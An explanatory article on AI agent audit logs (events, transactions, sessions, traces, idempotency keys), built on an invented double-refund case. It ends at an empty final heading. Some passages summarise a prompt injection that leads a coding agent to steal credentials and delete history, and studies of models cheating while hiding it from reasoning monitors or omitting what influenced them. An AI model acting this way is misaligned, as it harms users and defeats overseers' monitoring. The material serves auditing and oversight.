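# Sessions, transactions and events: the records used to reconstruct what an AI system did

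## The three units in which an AI system's actions are recorded

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. It may search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay out money, and each result helps it choose the next step. The companies that run agents, their auditors and anyone who investigates an accident work from records of these actions, which come in three units. An event is the record of one thing that happened, such as a single tool call. A transaction is the group of events that belong to one piece of work, such as one refund. A session is one continuous run of the system, or one conversation with it, and may contain many transactions.

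### The parts of an agent and its log

An agent is usually built around a language model, which takes in and produces text. It cannot move money by itself. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft vocabulary from an open-source software monitoring project, describes an agent as a model that has external tools and can plan and carry out a task on its own. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, adds that humans intervene little or not at all in the individual actions. The records matter largely because most of an agent's actions have no human witness whom an investigator could ask.

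The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model reads, runs the tools and usually writes the log. A tool call is a request by the model that the harness run a function, a command or an outside service. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation of a dashboard for inspecting agents, describes a cycle in which the model reads its input and produces a response, which can contain a tool call. The tool returns a result, which is added to the model's input, and the model can then respond again. A log that holds only the tool call therefore does not show that anything happened outside the model.

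A log is the stored series of such records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. The logging software fixes some of the content, such as the model's identifier and the links between operations, while the users' questions, the retrieved documents and the model's messages are mostly free text. Logs also differ in how much they record. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an interaction log, which contains the prompts and responses visible at the model's interface, from a runtime trace, which contains each tool call with its arguments and result. For a support agent that pays refunds, an interaction log would contain the customer's request and the agent's answer, but not the payment calls.

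### Event, transaction and session

An event records one thing that happened: a prompt, a model response, a tool call or a tool's result. A tool call and its result count as two events because time passes between them and the result may never arrive. *LEDGER* (2026), a method for auditing agents, has a similar bottom layer called "trace records". These contain only observations, and any account of the agent's reasoning or of how its task was organised belongs to a later layer.

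A transaction groups the events that belong to one piece of work with a result that someone can check. A single refund is a transaction, because the payment provider's ledger shows whether the right sum went to the right customer. A single code change is also a transaction, because the tests either pass or fail. Logging software can record an event as it happens, but it cannot record a transaction that way. Someone has to decide where the piece of work starts and stops, and the harness has to copy a shared value, such as an order number, into each event so that a reader can join the events later.

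The *Guidelines* count both a one-shot prompt and an agent's run across many tool calls as sessions. In *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses recorded use of the coding agents Claude and Codex, sessions had more than 9 user requests on average and 137 at the 99th percentile. Agents took about 8 steps and 11 tool calls per request, so an average session had roughly a hundred tool calls. Where a session begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. Sharif marks the start and end of each session with special records, while on OpenAI's platform a follow-up message continues the existing session.

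### A refund that went out twice

An invented case shows the three units together. A shop's support agent may refund up to 50 euros per call. A customer asks for refunds on three orders: A for 40 euros, B for 45 and C for 30, a total of 115. The refund for A goes through. The call for B times out, meaning no answer arrives within the time the harness allows, so the agent repeats it and receives a confirmation. The refund for C goes through. But the payment provider had also carried out the first request for B, and only its answer was lost. B was therefore refunded twice, and the shop paid out 160 euros instead of 115.

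| No. | Event | Content | Transaction | Paid, according to the provider's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message | Customer asks for refunds on A, B and C | | |
| 2 | Tool call | Refund order A, 40 euros | A | |
| 3 | Result | Confirmed | A | 40 |
| 4 | Tool call | Refund order B, 45 euros | B | |
| 5 | Result | Timeout | B | 45 |
| 6 | Tool call | Refund order B, 45 euros | B | |
| 7 | Result | Confirmed | B | 45 |
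| 8 | Tool call | Refund order C, 30 euros | C | |
| 9 | Result | Confirmed | C | 30 |
| 10 | Reply | Agent tells the customer that the refunds are complete | | |

That makes ten events, three transactions and one session. Refunds A and C have two events each, and refund B has four. The message and the reply concern all three refunds, so they belong to the session as a whole.

Every call stays under the limit of 50 euros, so no single call breaks the rule. The last column comes from the payment provider and does not appear in the agent's own log. In that log, the confirmed refunds add up to 115 euros, exactly what the shop owed, and the call that Sent the extra 45 euros is recorded only as a "timeout". Sharif's format uses this outcome value for an action that exceeded its time budget, which leaves open whether the money moved. Only the provider's ledger, a counterpart record (a log kept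 by the system on which the agent acted), can settle that. Still, the agent's log shows two calls for the same order inside one transaction, which is reason enough to check the ledger. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, reports that a draft international standard lists failed operations and retry attempts, here events 4 to 7, among the information to log.

A full record also keeps the model response that produced each call. The table omits these responses, which would bring it to fourteen rows. An investigator would probably read the response that led to event 6 first, because it may show whether the model treated the timeout as proof that no payment had gone out.

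### Where the ideas come from

The technical sense of "transaction" comes from databases, where it means a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. A bank transfer, for example, takes money from one account and adds it to another, and if it fails halfway, the database undoes the change it has already made. In agent records, a transaction also groups related actions, but without that guarantee. In the refund example, the actions run across a model, a harness and an outside payment provider, with no shared database that could undo a stray attempt.

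The single event is modeled on the entry in a security audit log. Operators of shared computers record who logged in, who opened which file and whether the system allowed it, to trace intruders or dishonest employees. Each entry has to make sense by itself, so it includes an actor, an action, a time and an outcome. Sharif's format follows this pattern closely, requiring fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome in every record.

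The practice of nesting small records inside larger ones comes mostly from distributed tracing. One click on a web page can set off work on dozens of servers, and engineers need to see which operations belonged together and how long each took. In tracing, each timed operation gets a record called a span, and the spans that one request set off form a tree called a trace. *$A^2E$* (2026), a system for auditing agents, adopts this model from OpenTelemetry, with a top span that covers the whole run and the model calls and tool calls below it. The model fits agents well, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists things that distributed tracing does not fully capture, among them retrieved passages, items in an agent's memory, messages between agents, and changes in outside systems, such as the first payment for order B.

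### Other names for the same units

Vendors and researchers use many other names for these units. Splunk's *Sessions Overview*, part of the documentation for a monitoring product, uses span, trace and session, and counts one user message with its reply as one trace. OpenAI uses step, turn and session, and records each step as a span and each turn as a trace. These two sets of terms match each other well, but they match "transaction" less well, because a turn ends when the agent finishes a cycle of work, whether or not the refund or the code change is complete. The customer in the example sent one message with three requests, so either product would show one trace for three transactions. If the agent had needed to ask a question about order B first, that refund would have taken two turns.

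The smallest units also differ slightly. OpenAI's tool span holds a call together with its result, so events 2 to 9 would become four spans. A turn can also be large. One recorded turn in OpenAI's documentation lasted 1 minute and 37 seconds and contained a main agent, two subagents, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls.

Research prototypes divide the records in still other ways. *AgentTether* (2026), a tool for diagnosing and correcting agents while they run, groups raw events into "transition units", each containing the context the agent had, its reasoning in words, its action and the feedback. Refund B would take up two of these units. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) uses "session" only for one full run of a task, which includes segments such as a planning phase, so its sessions may be no bigger than a transaction.

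Wang and colleagues use another set of terms, execution, invocation and communication, to sort logging methods by where they observe an agent, not by the size of the unit they record. Execution covers a whole run or workflow, invocation covers individual calls to models and tools, and communication covers the boundaries between agents and other components.

| Source | Closest to an event | Closest to a transaction | Closest to a session |
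|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | Span | Trace (one message and its reply) | Session |
| OpenAI | Step, recorded as a span | Turn, recorded as a trace | Session |
| *TraceLab* | Step or tool call | Request | Session |
| *AgentTether* | Intercepted event | Transition unit (often smaller) | Run |
| Sharif | Audit record | None | Session |
| Wang and colleagues | Invocation | None | Execution |

"Communication" has no column of its own, since a message between two agents can occur at any point in a run.

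No standard sets the meanings of "session", "transaction" and "event". The closest is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging. It defines "log" and defines "log entry" as the basic unit of a log. Its list of terms doesn't include "event", "transaction" or "session", although the text refers to events throughout. According to VDE, the draft imposes no fixed schema. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the standard had reached the final-draft stage but was not yet final.

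OpenTelemetry has a single identifier for a conversation, which it explains in brackets as "session, thread". It marks its agent conventions as "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on a vendor's site, that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several competing proposals. Sharif's individual draft, valid for six months at most, defines an audit record and a session but no unit between them. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that holds session metadata and exchanges of messages. Another IETF draft uses "agent trace" for the internal entries of an agent session, whereas at OpenAI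 a trace covers one turn. Anyone comparing two logs has to check what each supplier means by "trace" before counting anything.

### Stopping an action and explaining it

People can use these records to help stop an action while the agent is still working, or to help explain one afterwards. ISO/IEC's draft makes the same distinction between situations that require access to logs in real time or close to it and those that allow delayed analysis.

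A control can stop an action only if it receives the record before the harness carries out the action. Sharif's format therefore has a field that shows whether a record was made before, during or after the action, and Sharif points out in the draft that a record made afterwards cannot prove that any check came first. In the refund case, a control that has events 4 and 5 and receives event 6 before the request is sent can hold the second refund for B until the provider has confirmed what happened to the first.

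Once the request has gone out, the same rows can only help the shop work out why 160 euros left its account and which 45 euros to ask for back. OpenAI's platform uses separate records for the two purposes. Live session events show progress while the agent works, and the platform builds the trace after the turn ends. All four refund calls happen in one turn, so the trace would appear only after the money had left the account.

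## Recording a single event

Event 6 in the refund example is the repeated request to pay back 45 euros for order B. What the harness recorded about that call determines whether anyone can stop it in time or explain it a week later. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, lists what operators need to learn from such records: what the agent accessed or attempted, which credential it used, which policy decision applied and what side effects followed. An entry containing only "refund, order B" leaves out almost all of this information.

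### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question it answers | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which record is this? | Event 6 |
| Time | When did it happen, and in what order? | After the timeout in event 5 |
| Session | Which run or conversation did it belong to? | This customer's chat |
| Actor | Who acted, and with whose authority? | The support agent, with the shop's payment key |
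| Model and version | Which model chose the action? | The exact release that answered |
| Complete input | What text did the model receive? | Instructions, the customer's message, all earlier results |
| Output | What did the model propose? | A second refund for order B |
| Tool arguments | What did the harness send? | Order B, 45 euros |
| Result | What came back? | Confirmed (event 7) |
| Permission decision | Did a rule or a person allow it? | Allowed, because 45 is below 50 |
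| Policy version | Which rules applied at that moment? | The version with the 50-euro limit |

Every record needs an identifier, a time, a session and an actor. The other fields belong in different records. The record of the model response before event 6 identifies the model and contains the complete input and the output. Event 6 contains the arguments and the permission decision, and event 7 contains the result.

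Timestamps do not always establish the order of events, because agents often run several calls at the same time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype recorder that adds an increasing counter to each event and a label to calls that ran simultaneously. Without the label, a reader could assume that one result caused another because it reached the recorder first.

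"Actor" covers several identities. *OpenPort Protocol* has separate fields for the software integration, the credential, the user whose access rights applied and the person who approved the action. In the refund case, the approver field would be empty. If the shop later learns that a payment key has leaked, it can use the credential field to find every refund made with that key.

A model's name may not be enough to identify it, because customers often request a model by a general name that the provider can later point to a newer release. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format with one field for the model requested and another for the model that answered. In their example, the second field includes a release date. The format requires the harness's name and version but makes both model fields optional. Bindschaedler and colleagues also record fingerprints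 of the agent's code, tools and add-ons, since a change in any of them can change what the agent does.

They also record the model's proposed action separately from the command the harness sent, because the two can differ. If the model proposes a refund of 45 euros and a faulty conversion into cents changes it to 4,500 euros, a log with only the proposal would not show the fault, and a log with only the command would make it look like the model's error.

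Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A plain text search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a lookup in the field for policy checks returned only the correct event. They wrote the queries themselves and compared their recorder with a bare log, so the advantage over a mature audit system could well be smaller.

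### Permission and policy version

Suppose the shop lowers its limit from 50 euros to 40 the day after the double refund. An auditor who checks the log against the current rules would conclude that both payments for order B exceeded the limit, although the earlier limit allowed each one. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore record which check evaluated the action, its verdict (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and the version of the policy in force. *OpenPort Protocol* adds a reason code, which distinguishes an agent that exceeded its permissions from one that sent too many requests.

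For a human approval, Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved, when, and what request the approver saw. The wording of the request matters because a supervisor who clicked "yes" under "Retry the failed refund for order B?" did not knowingly approve a second payment.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls for an authorization that comes before the action and is tied to its arguments, so that approval for 45 euros cannot cover a call for 450. This would not be enough in the refund case, because events 4 and 6 have identical arguments and an approval tied only to "order B, 45 euros" would cover both. The approval also has to name the individual call or expire after one use.

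Many logs lack this information. Wang and colleagues found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, but fewer keep permissions or reasoning. They say this is because logging software can observe inputs and outputs directly as the agent runs, whereas a developer has to deliberately attach the permission to the action.

### Why a call and its result are two events

Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems, describes separate records for the start and end of each tool call, both with the same call identifier. Kainan and Hershman use the same design. In their sample log, an agent asks a server for a list of its routes, and the answer arrives 0.63 seconds later under the same identifier. An earlier call, to read the company's development guidelines, has no result event. The sample is only an illustration,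 but if a real log had this gap, a reader could not tell from it whether the agent ever received the guidelines.

The order number can't replace a call identifier. If the provider's answer to the first request for B arrives after the agent has sent the second, the harness has two open calls for the same order and the same sum, but only one confirmation. Only an identifier unique to each call shows which request the provider has confirmed. If a second confirmation follows, the agent's own log is enough to flag a double payment, without waiting for the ledger.

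Recording the call and its result separately also helps when the harness crashes. If the harness writes one combined record after the result comes back, a crash while it is waiting leaves no record of the call, which may already have moved money. If it records the call first, the investigator at least finds a request without a result and knows where to look.

### The model's complete input

The user's message is often the least informative part of what a model reads. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to summarise recent issue reports and update the documentation. Hidden instructions in one report lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The user's message is harmless, and each tool call in the log looks legitimate. The explanation for the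 agent's actions is in the issue report, which the model read as part of its input.

A complete input therefore includes the standing instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, items from memory and the results of previous calls, all in the form in which the model received them. The form could change the conclusion about event 6. The payment tool may have returned "timeout", which the harness changed to "Refund failed, please try again" before passing it to the model. If the log contained only the raw result, the model would look careless. The complete input would show that the model had received an instruction to retry.

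Products do not always keep this text. For model calls, the fields Microsoft lists include the model's name and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) going in and coming out, which are 29,828 and 871 in the example values. These counts are useful for working out costs, but an investigator can tell from them only that the model read a long text, not what it contained. The same product logs the results of tool calls, so an investigator could rebuild part of the input, but the standing instructions and any rewording by the harness would still be missing.

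### Coverage and fidelity

A log can fail because an action is missing or because the record of an action contains too little. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, measure these failures separately, as coverage and fidelity. Their Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : \hat{F}(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

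Here $S_{rel}$ is the set of actions that matter for the audit, and $\hat{F}(s)$ is the set of fields about action $s$ that a reader can recover from all the records together. One surviving field is enough for an action to count as covered. Record Fidelity (RF) then measures how much survives for each covered action:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

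$S_{cov}$ contains the relevant actions with at least one surviving field, and $F_{obs}(s)$ is the smallest set of fields a reader needs to reconstruct what action $s$ did to the outside world. If relevant actions took place but the log contains none of them, RF is 0 by definition. If no relevant actions took place, both measures are 1.

In the refund example, the relevant actions are the four refund calls, each taken together with its result. To reconstruct one of them, a reader needs the tool's name, the order number, the amount and the result. Suppose that the log keeps all four calls but drops amounts and results. Every call still has two of its four fields, so:

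$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{4}{4} = 1 \qquad \mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{4}\right) = 0.5$$

Perfect coverage thus goes together with a log that cannot show how much money the agent tried to pay, or whether any of it was confirmed. The opposite failure looks quite different:

| Log | ACR | RF | What an investigator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four calls, without amounts or results | 1 | 0.5 | Two requests for order B, with no sums or outcomes |
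| The repeated call missing, the other three complete | 0.75 | 1 | A timeout for order B and no sign of a second request |
| All four calls complete | 1 | 1 | Two requests for order B, one confirmed and one timed out |

For this incident, the log with half its fields is arguably more useful than the one with perfect fidelity, because it shows the second request for order B. Even a score of 1 on both measures does not establish what happened. One result in the complete log is only "timeout", and RF counts a field as present regardless of what its content proves.

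The scores also depend on choices someone makes beforehand. If the shop added the time and the agent's name to the list of necessary fields, and the log kept both, RF would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 with no new information about the money. ACR has a more basic problem, because an auditor has to know how many relevant actions took place to compute it. A log that missed some of them can't supply that number, though the provider's ledger could. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* for this reason checks a record's completeness separately from its integrity, meaning whether anyone has altered it.

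Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guidance on what score is good enough. A more practical approach is to start from a rule and identify the fields needed to check it. They prove that if a required field is missing from every record that could bear on a rule, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". Without amounts, even a log of ten thousand refund calls can't show whether the agent kept to the 50-euro limit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* extends the point from single actions to statements about many of them. A shop could not use such a log to support a claim to its insurer that "our agent has never refunded more than 50 euros in one call".

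### Full content or a hash

Storing every input and result in full creates a security risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain the task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. It recommends removing sensitive fields from tool inputs before storage. That protects customers but makes the record less complete, and nobody can restore a deleted field if it later matters.

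Some systems store a hash instead, a short value computed from the content. The same content always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. Nobody can read the original text directly from the hash.

| What the operator keeps | What an investigator can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Full content only | What the stored record contains now | Whether someone changed it after the event |
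| Hash only | Whether a copy from elsewhere matches the original | What the event contained, if nobody has a copy |
| Full content, with the hash in a safe place | What the event record contained, and that it is unchanged | Whether the record was true and nothing was missing |

Suppose the shop stored only a hash of the provider's answer in event 7. If the provider later produces a message that confirms 45 euros for order B, the shop can hash that message and show that it matches the one it received. If the provider has deleted its copy, the hash proves only that a record existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as a limit of their recorder, which keeps hashes in one place and encrypted content in another. The recorder gives each event its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events while the other thousand stay encrypted.

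A hash does not always hide the data it was made from. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes a logging format for clinical AI that replaces patient identifiers with hashes. Anyone with a list of patients could hash each identifier and look for a match, unless the system mixes in a secret value before hashing. Refund amounts are even easier to recover, because a limit of 50 euros allows only 5,000 possible sums in whole cents, and a computer can test all of them almost instantly.

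This kind of guessing can also help an investigator. In Kainan and Hershman's sample log, the agent reports that it has added code to a new file, but the result event gives the hash of an empty file. The hash is probably a placeholder in an invented example. In a real log, an investigator could use it to contradict the agent's report without seeing the file.

Neither a hash nor a digital signature makes a record true. Kainan and Hershman stress that a valid signature shows who produced a statement and that it is intact, but not that its claims are correct or that it includes every relevant fact. If the harness wrote "confirmed" by mistake, the hash will preserve the mistake. Who writes the event, and whether the hash is stored out of reach of anyone who might want to alter it, therefore matter as much as the method.

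### Recorded reasoning

Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Kainan and Hershman log it as a separate event. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out and record only the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text differs between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

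Leaving out the reasoning removes the only field that bears directly on motive. Before event 6, the model might have written that the first payment had failed and that the customer was still owed 45 euros. It might instead have written that the payment had possibly gone through, but that a repeat would close the case sooner. The tool call would be the same either way. In the first case, the shop should probably reword its timeout message. In the second, the agent repeats payments even after identifying the risk, and a new message may not help.

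Experiments from 2025 give mixed results on whether such text reflects what drove the action. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the monitored model hard against reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

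Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models quiz questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models date from early 2025, and answering a quiz is quite different from operating a payment system, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents in use today. But the results do show that a model's reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. An investigator who finds no mention of a suspicious document in the reasoning before a tool call should therefore not conclude that the document had no influence.

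Reasoning that someone reconstructs later is even weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a tool, Watson, that reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. The agent never produced this text, so anyone who adds it to a log should label it as an inference.

An investigator can test recorded reasoning against other events. If the reasoning includes a claim that the provider rejected the first payment, the timeout in event 5 contradicts it. The complete input allows a better test, similar to the quiz experiment. The shop can run the same model release many times on the original input and on a copy in which "timeout" is replaced with "payment status unknown", then compare how often the model repeats the refund. This shows what tends to trigger the retry, though not necessarily what triggered it that day. The shop needs the input text itself for this test,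 because a hash could only confirm that a text found elsewhere matched the original.

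## Grouping events into transactions

Events 4 to 7 all concern the refund for order B. That is easy to see in a table of ten rows, but harder in the logs of a busy shop, which may record thousands of events an hour on several machines. Tracing software can record which operation triggered which, but it does not distinguish one refund from another.

### The trace for order B

Three identifiers are enough to build a trace. All spans from one request share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and a parent identifier, which is the identifier of the span that called it. The top span has no parent. Microsoft puts all three identifiers on every event in its agent's log.

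Suppose the refund tool runs on a payment server that belongs to the shop and forwards each request to the provider. The provider pays, but the server's answer to the first request never reaches the harness. With OpenTelemetry's names for spans and shortened identifiers, the part of the trace about order B looks like this:

```
Trace 7c1e
invoke_agent support-agent         span 01   no parent
├── chat model-x                   span 02   parent 01
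├── execute_tool refund_order      span 03   parent 01   timeout
│   └── payment server             span 04   parent 03   paid 45 euros
├── chat model-x                   span 05   parent 01
└── execute_tool refund_order      span 06   parent 01   confirmed
    └── payment server             span 07   parent 06   paid 45 euros
```

The `invoke_agent` span covers the agent's run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names a model call by its operation, here `chat`, and the model. The monitoring company Axiom documents the matching pattern for tool calls. Span 03 covers events 4 and 5, and span 06 covers events 6 and 7. Span 04 is the useful line because it shows that the provider paid even though the harness recorded a timeout.

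The full trace also contains the refunds for A and C, and the identifiers don't distinguish between them. OpenTelemetry has no field that identifies a single refund, and it leaves out the text of messages unless the operator opts in. A trace with the default settings could therefore contain several refund calls without showing which order each one was for. The shop can solve this by adding an order number field to every span.

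A later version of the conventions adds a span called `invoke_workflow` for a process made up of several agents or operations. Its name field describes a type of process, such as "customer_support_pipeline", so it does not identify one customer's refund either. Not all frameworks for building agents will use the span. OpenTelemetry expects CrewAI to use it, since CrewAI treats a group of agents as separate from an agent. It does not expect this of ADK, where the coordinator of other agents is itself an agent. The same refund could therefore produce span trees with different structures in the two frameworks.

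### When a service drops the identifier

Programs on different machines can build one tree only if each caller passes its identifiers to the program it calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, documented fixed field names for passing these identifiers in its July 2026 version. With these names, a trace can start in the harness, follow a tool call through the tool server to whatever that server calls, and appear as a single tree.

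The main field is called `traceparent`, and it travels in the metadata of the tool call. An example from the Model Context Protocol has this value:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string identifies the trace, the shorter one identifies the calling span, and the last two digits indicate whether the caller is recording the trace. If the payment server ignores this value, it starts a new trace for each request:

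```
Trace 7c1e
invoke_agent support-agent         span 01   no parent
├── execute_tool refund_order      span 03   parent 01   timeout
└── execute_tool refund_order      span 06   parent 01   confirmed

Trace b904
payment server                     span 04   no parent   paid 45 euros

Trace d21f
payment server                     span 07   no parent   paid 45 euros
```

All the records are still there, but no payment is grouped under the timeout anymore. An investigator has to match the payments to the calls some other way, which takes a minute if the server logged the order number. If it logged only sums and times, either payment could belong to any customer who received 45 euros around then, and the clocks on the two machines may differ by more than the gap between the calls.

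Using a different field name causes the same problem. The Model Context Protocol's design document for these fields gives the example of a program that puts the protocol's own name in front of `traceparent`, and warns that this "will break traces and log correlation". The receiving software also has to look for the field. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes code that adds the identifiers to every outgoing tool call. The code that reads them covers only tool servers running in the same process as the agent. With version 1 of the MCP software package, the code works by patching the package's private internals, whereas version 2 passes the identifiers on by itself.

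If another company runs the tool server, the shop depends on that company to read the field and pass it on. Even then, an outside payment provider will probably not share its spans, and the tree will end at the shop's own server. MCP has another field, `baggage`, for values the application chooses, and the shop could put the order number there. Each service that supports the field could copy the number into its own records, so that an investigator can still join the records if the tree breaks. An order number is better than a customer's name because the value may reach companies that don't need to know who the customer is.

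### Work that stops halfway

An agent's work, unlike a database transaction, can be left unfinished. If the harness crashes after the refund for A, the customer has 40 of the 115 euros, and no mechanism reverses that refund or continues with B and C. The shop would not want the refund reversed, because it owed the customer the 40 euros.

To correct the double refund for B, the shop has to take a new action, such as asking the customer to return 45 euros, and the customer may refuse. The record needs both the mistaken payment and the correction, because deleting the payment would make the shop's log disagree with the provider's ledger. Other actions, such as sending an email that has reached its recipient, cannot be corrected.

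A program using a database can also be left in doubt. If the connection drops as the database completes the transaction, the program does not know whether its changes took effect. But either all of them did or none did, and the program can reconnect and check. After event 5, the agent could similarly have asked the provider about order B before trying again.

The record of a transaction therefore needs at least three possible outcomes: done, failed and unknown. It also needs an outcome for each attempt, not only for the refund as a whole:

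| Moment | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Refund B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After event 4 | Waiting | | Open |
| After event 5 | Unknown | | Unknown |
| After event 6 | Unknown | Waiting | Unknown |
| After event 7 | Unknown | Done | Paid at least once |
| After a look at the ledger | Done | Done | Paid twice |

A harness with a single status field for refund B would replace "unknown" with "done" after event 7. That would hide the only sign of trouble, and no one would have a reason to check the ledger. A safer rule is to keep the refund open until every attempt has a known outcome.

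Common formats do not make this easy. OpenTelemetry requires an error type when an operation ends in an error, and its example values include "timeout" and "500", the HTTP code for an internal server error. A dashboard that counts errors would count both as failures, although the provider may have paid the refund in either case. OpenAI marks each span as completed, failed or incomplete. These values describe the agent's recorded work, so a refund call could be marked incomplete whether or not the provider paid. OpenAI is more careful about token counts, where a blank means unknown, not zero. The shop should likewise treat a missing refund result as unknown.

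Microsoft's fault-finding agent writes a transaction-level record for each fault it handles. The record includes the fault's identifier and status, the response plan the agent followed, and the start and finish times. Another field shows whether the agent resolved the fault, but it allows only "true" or "false", with no value for a repair that nobody has checked. The fields for tool calls do not include the fault's identifier, so a reader has to match the calls to the fault using the conversation or trace identifier that all events share.

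### Retries and the key that prevents a second payment

In the trace for order B, both refund calls have span 01 as their parent, and nothing in the tree marks one as a repeat of the other. If the customer had returned two items from order B, each worth 45 euros, two correct refunds would produce a tree of the same shape. The record of a retry therefore needs to include the identifier of the attempt it repeats, and preferably an attempt number.

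The request identifier can't be used to group events into a transaction, because it can change when a request is resent. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed a feature that let a client reconnect and collect an answer it had missed. If the connection breaks while the answer is on its way, the client now has to send the request again with a new identifier. The payment server may already have carried out the original request, and the new identifier makes the repeat look like a new order. Client software could also resend a request without involving the model, in which case one tool call in the agent's log would correspond to two requests at the payment server.

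Payment systems commonly deal with this through an idempotency key, a value that stays the same however often the client sends the request. It works in four steps:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for the refund, such as "refund-B-1", and records it.
2. The harness sends the key with the request. The provider pays and stores the key together with its answer.
3. The answer gets lost, and the harness sends the request again with the same key.
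4. The provider finds the key, returns the stored answer and pays nothing.

With such a key, event 7 would still have been a confirmation, but the shop would have paid 115 euros instead of 160. The provider has to support keys, and it may keep them only for a limited time, so a retry a month later could still cause a second payment. The harness should create the key, because a model that writes a new tool call might also write a new key. A second, legitimate refund for the same order needs a different key, "refund-B-2", or the provider will refuse to pay it.

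If both the shop and the provider record the key, an investigator can also use it afterwards to join the agent's log to the ledger line by line, even though the provider never saw the shop's trace. It is probably the most valuable linking identifier in this example, because it prevents the double payment and would help an investigator explain one if it happened.

### Whose authority each step used

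The trace shows that the agent called the payment server. It does not show who was entitled to order the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, keeps these matters apart and arranges the parties in five layers of authority. Applied to the refund for B, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would call for a record along these lines:

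| Layer | In the refund case | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | The customer | The request: one refund for order B |
| Operator | The shop | The rule that allows up to 50 euros per call |
| Main agent | The support agent | Its identity and the task it received |
| Sub-agent | None | The part of the task and the permissions handed on |
| Tool endpoint | The payment server | The operation, the order and the credential |

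According to the review, every action should trace back to what a person delegated and stay within it. By that standard, events 4 and 6 differ, although they have the same arguments and both comply with the 50-euro rule. The customer had asked for one refund for order B. If the first attempt succeeded, it fulfilled that request, and no one had authorized event 6. An auditor can see this only if the record connects the customer's request, both attempts and their outcomes.

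The shop's payment key works for any order, so its appearance in the log shows only that the shop's software made the refund, not who asked for it. A delegated credential is narrower. For example, the shop could give the agent a credential for refunds of up to 50 euros, and the agent's harness could exchange it for one that covers only a 45-euro refund on order B. Each handover should pass on the same authority or less. To check this, an auditor needs each step's record to show which credential the caller used, who issued it, what it allowed and which earlier credential it came from.

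Approvals belong in the same chain. Microsoft logs a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action as a separate event, and records whether the agent handled a fault autonomously or under review. Its documentation lists no field for the credential used in a tool call, so a reader could learn from this log that someone approved a repair, but would need another system's log to find out whose access rights the agent used to make it.

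A payment can be bad even when its chain of credentials is complete, because an agent following hidden instructions may use a valid credential. The review therefore calls for a second set of links to trace the content that prompted an action back to its origin.

### One piece of work in several sessions

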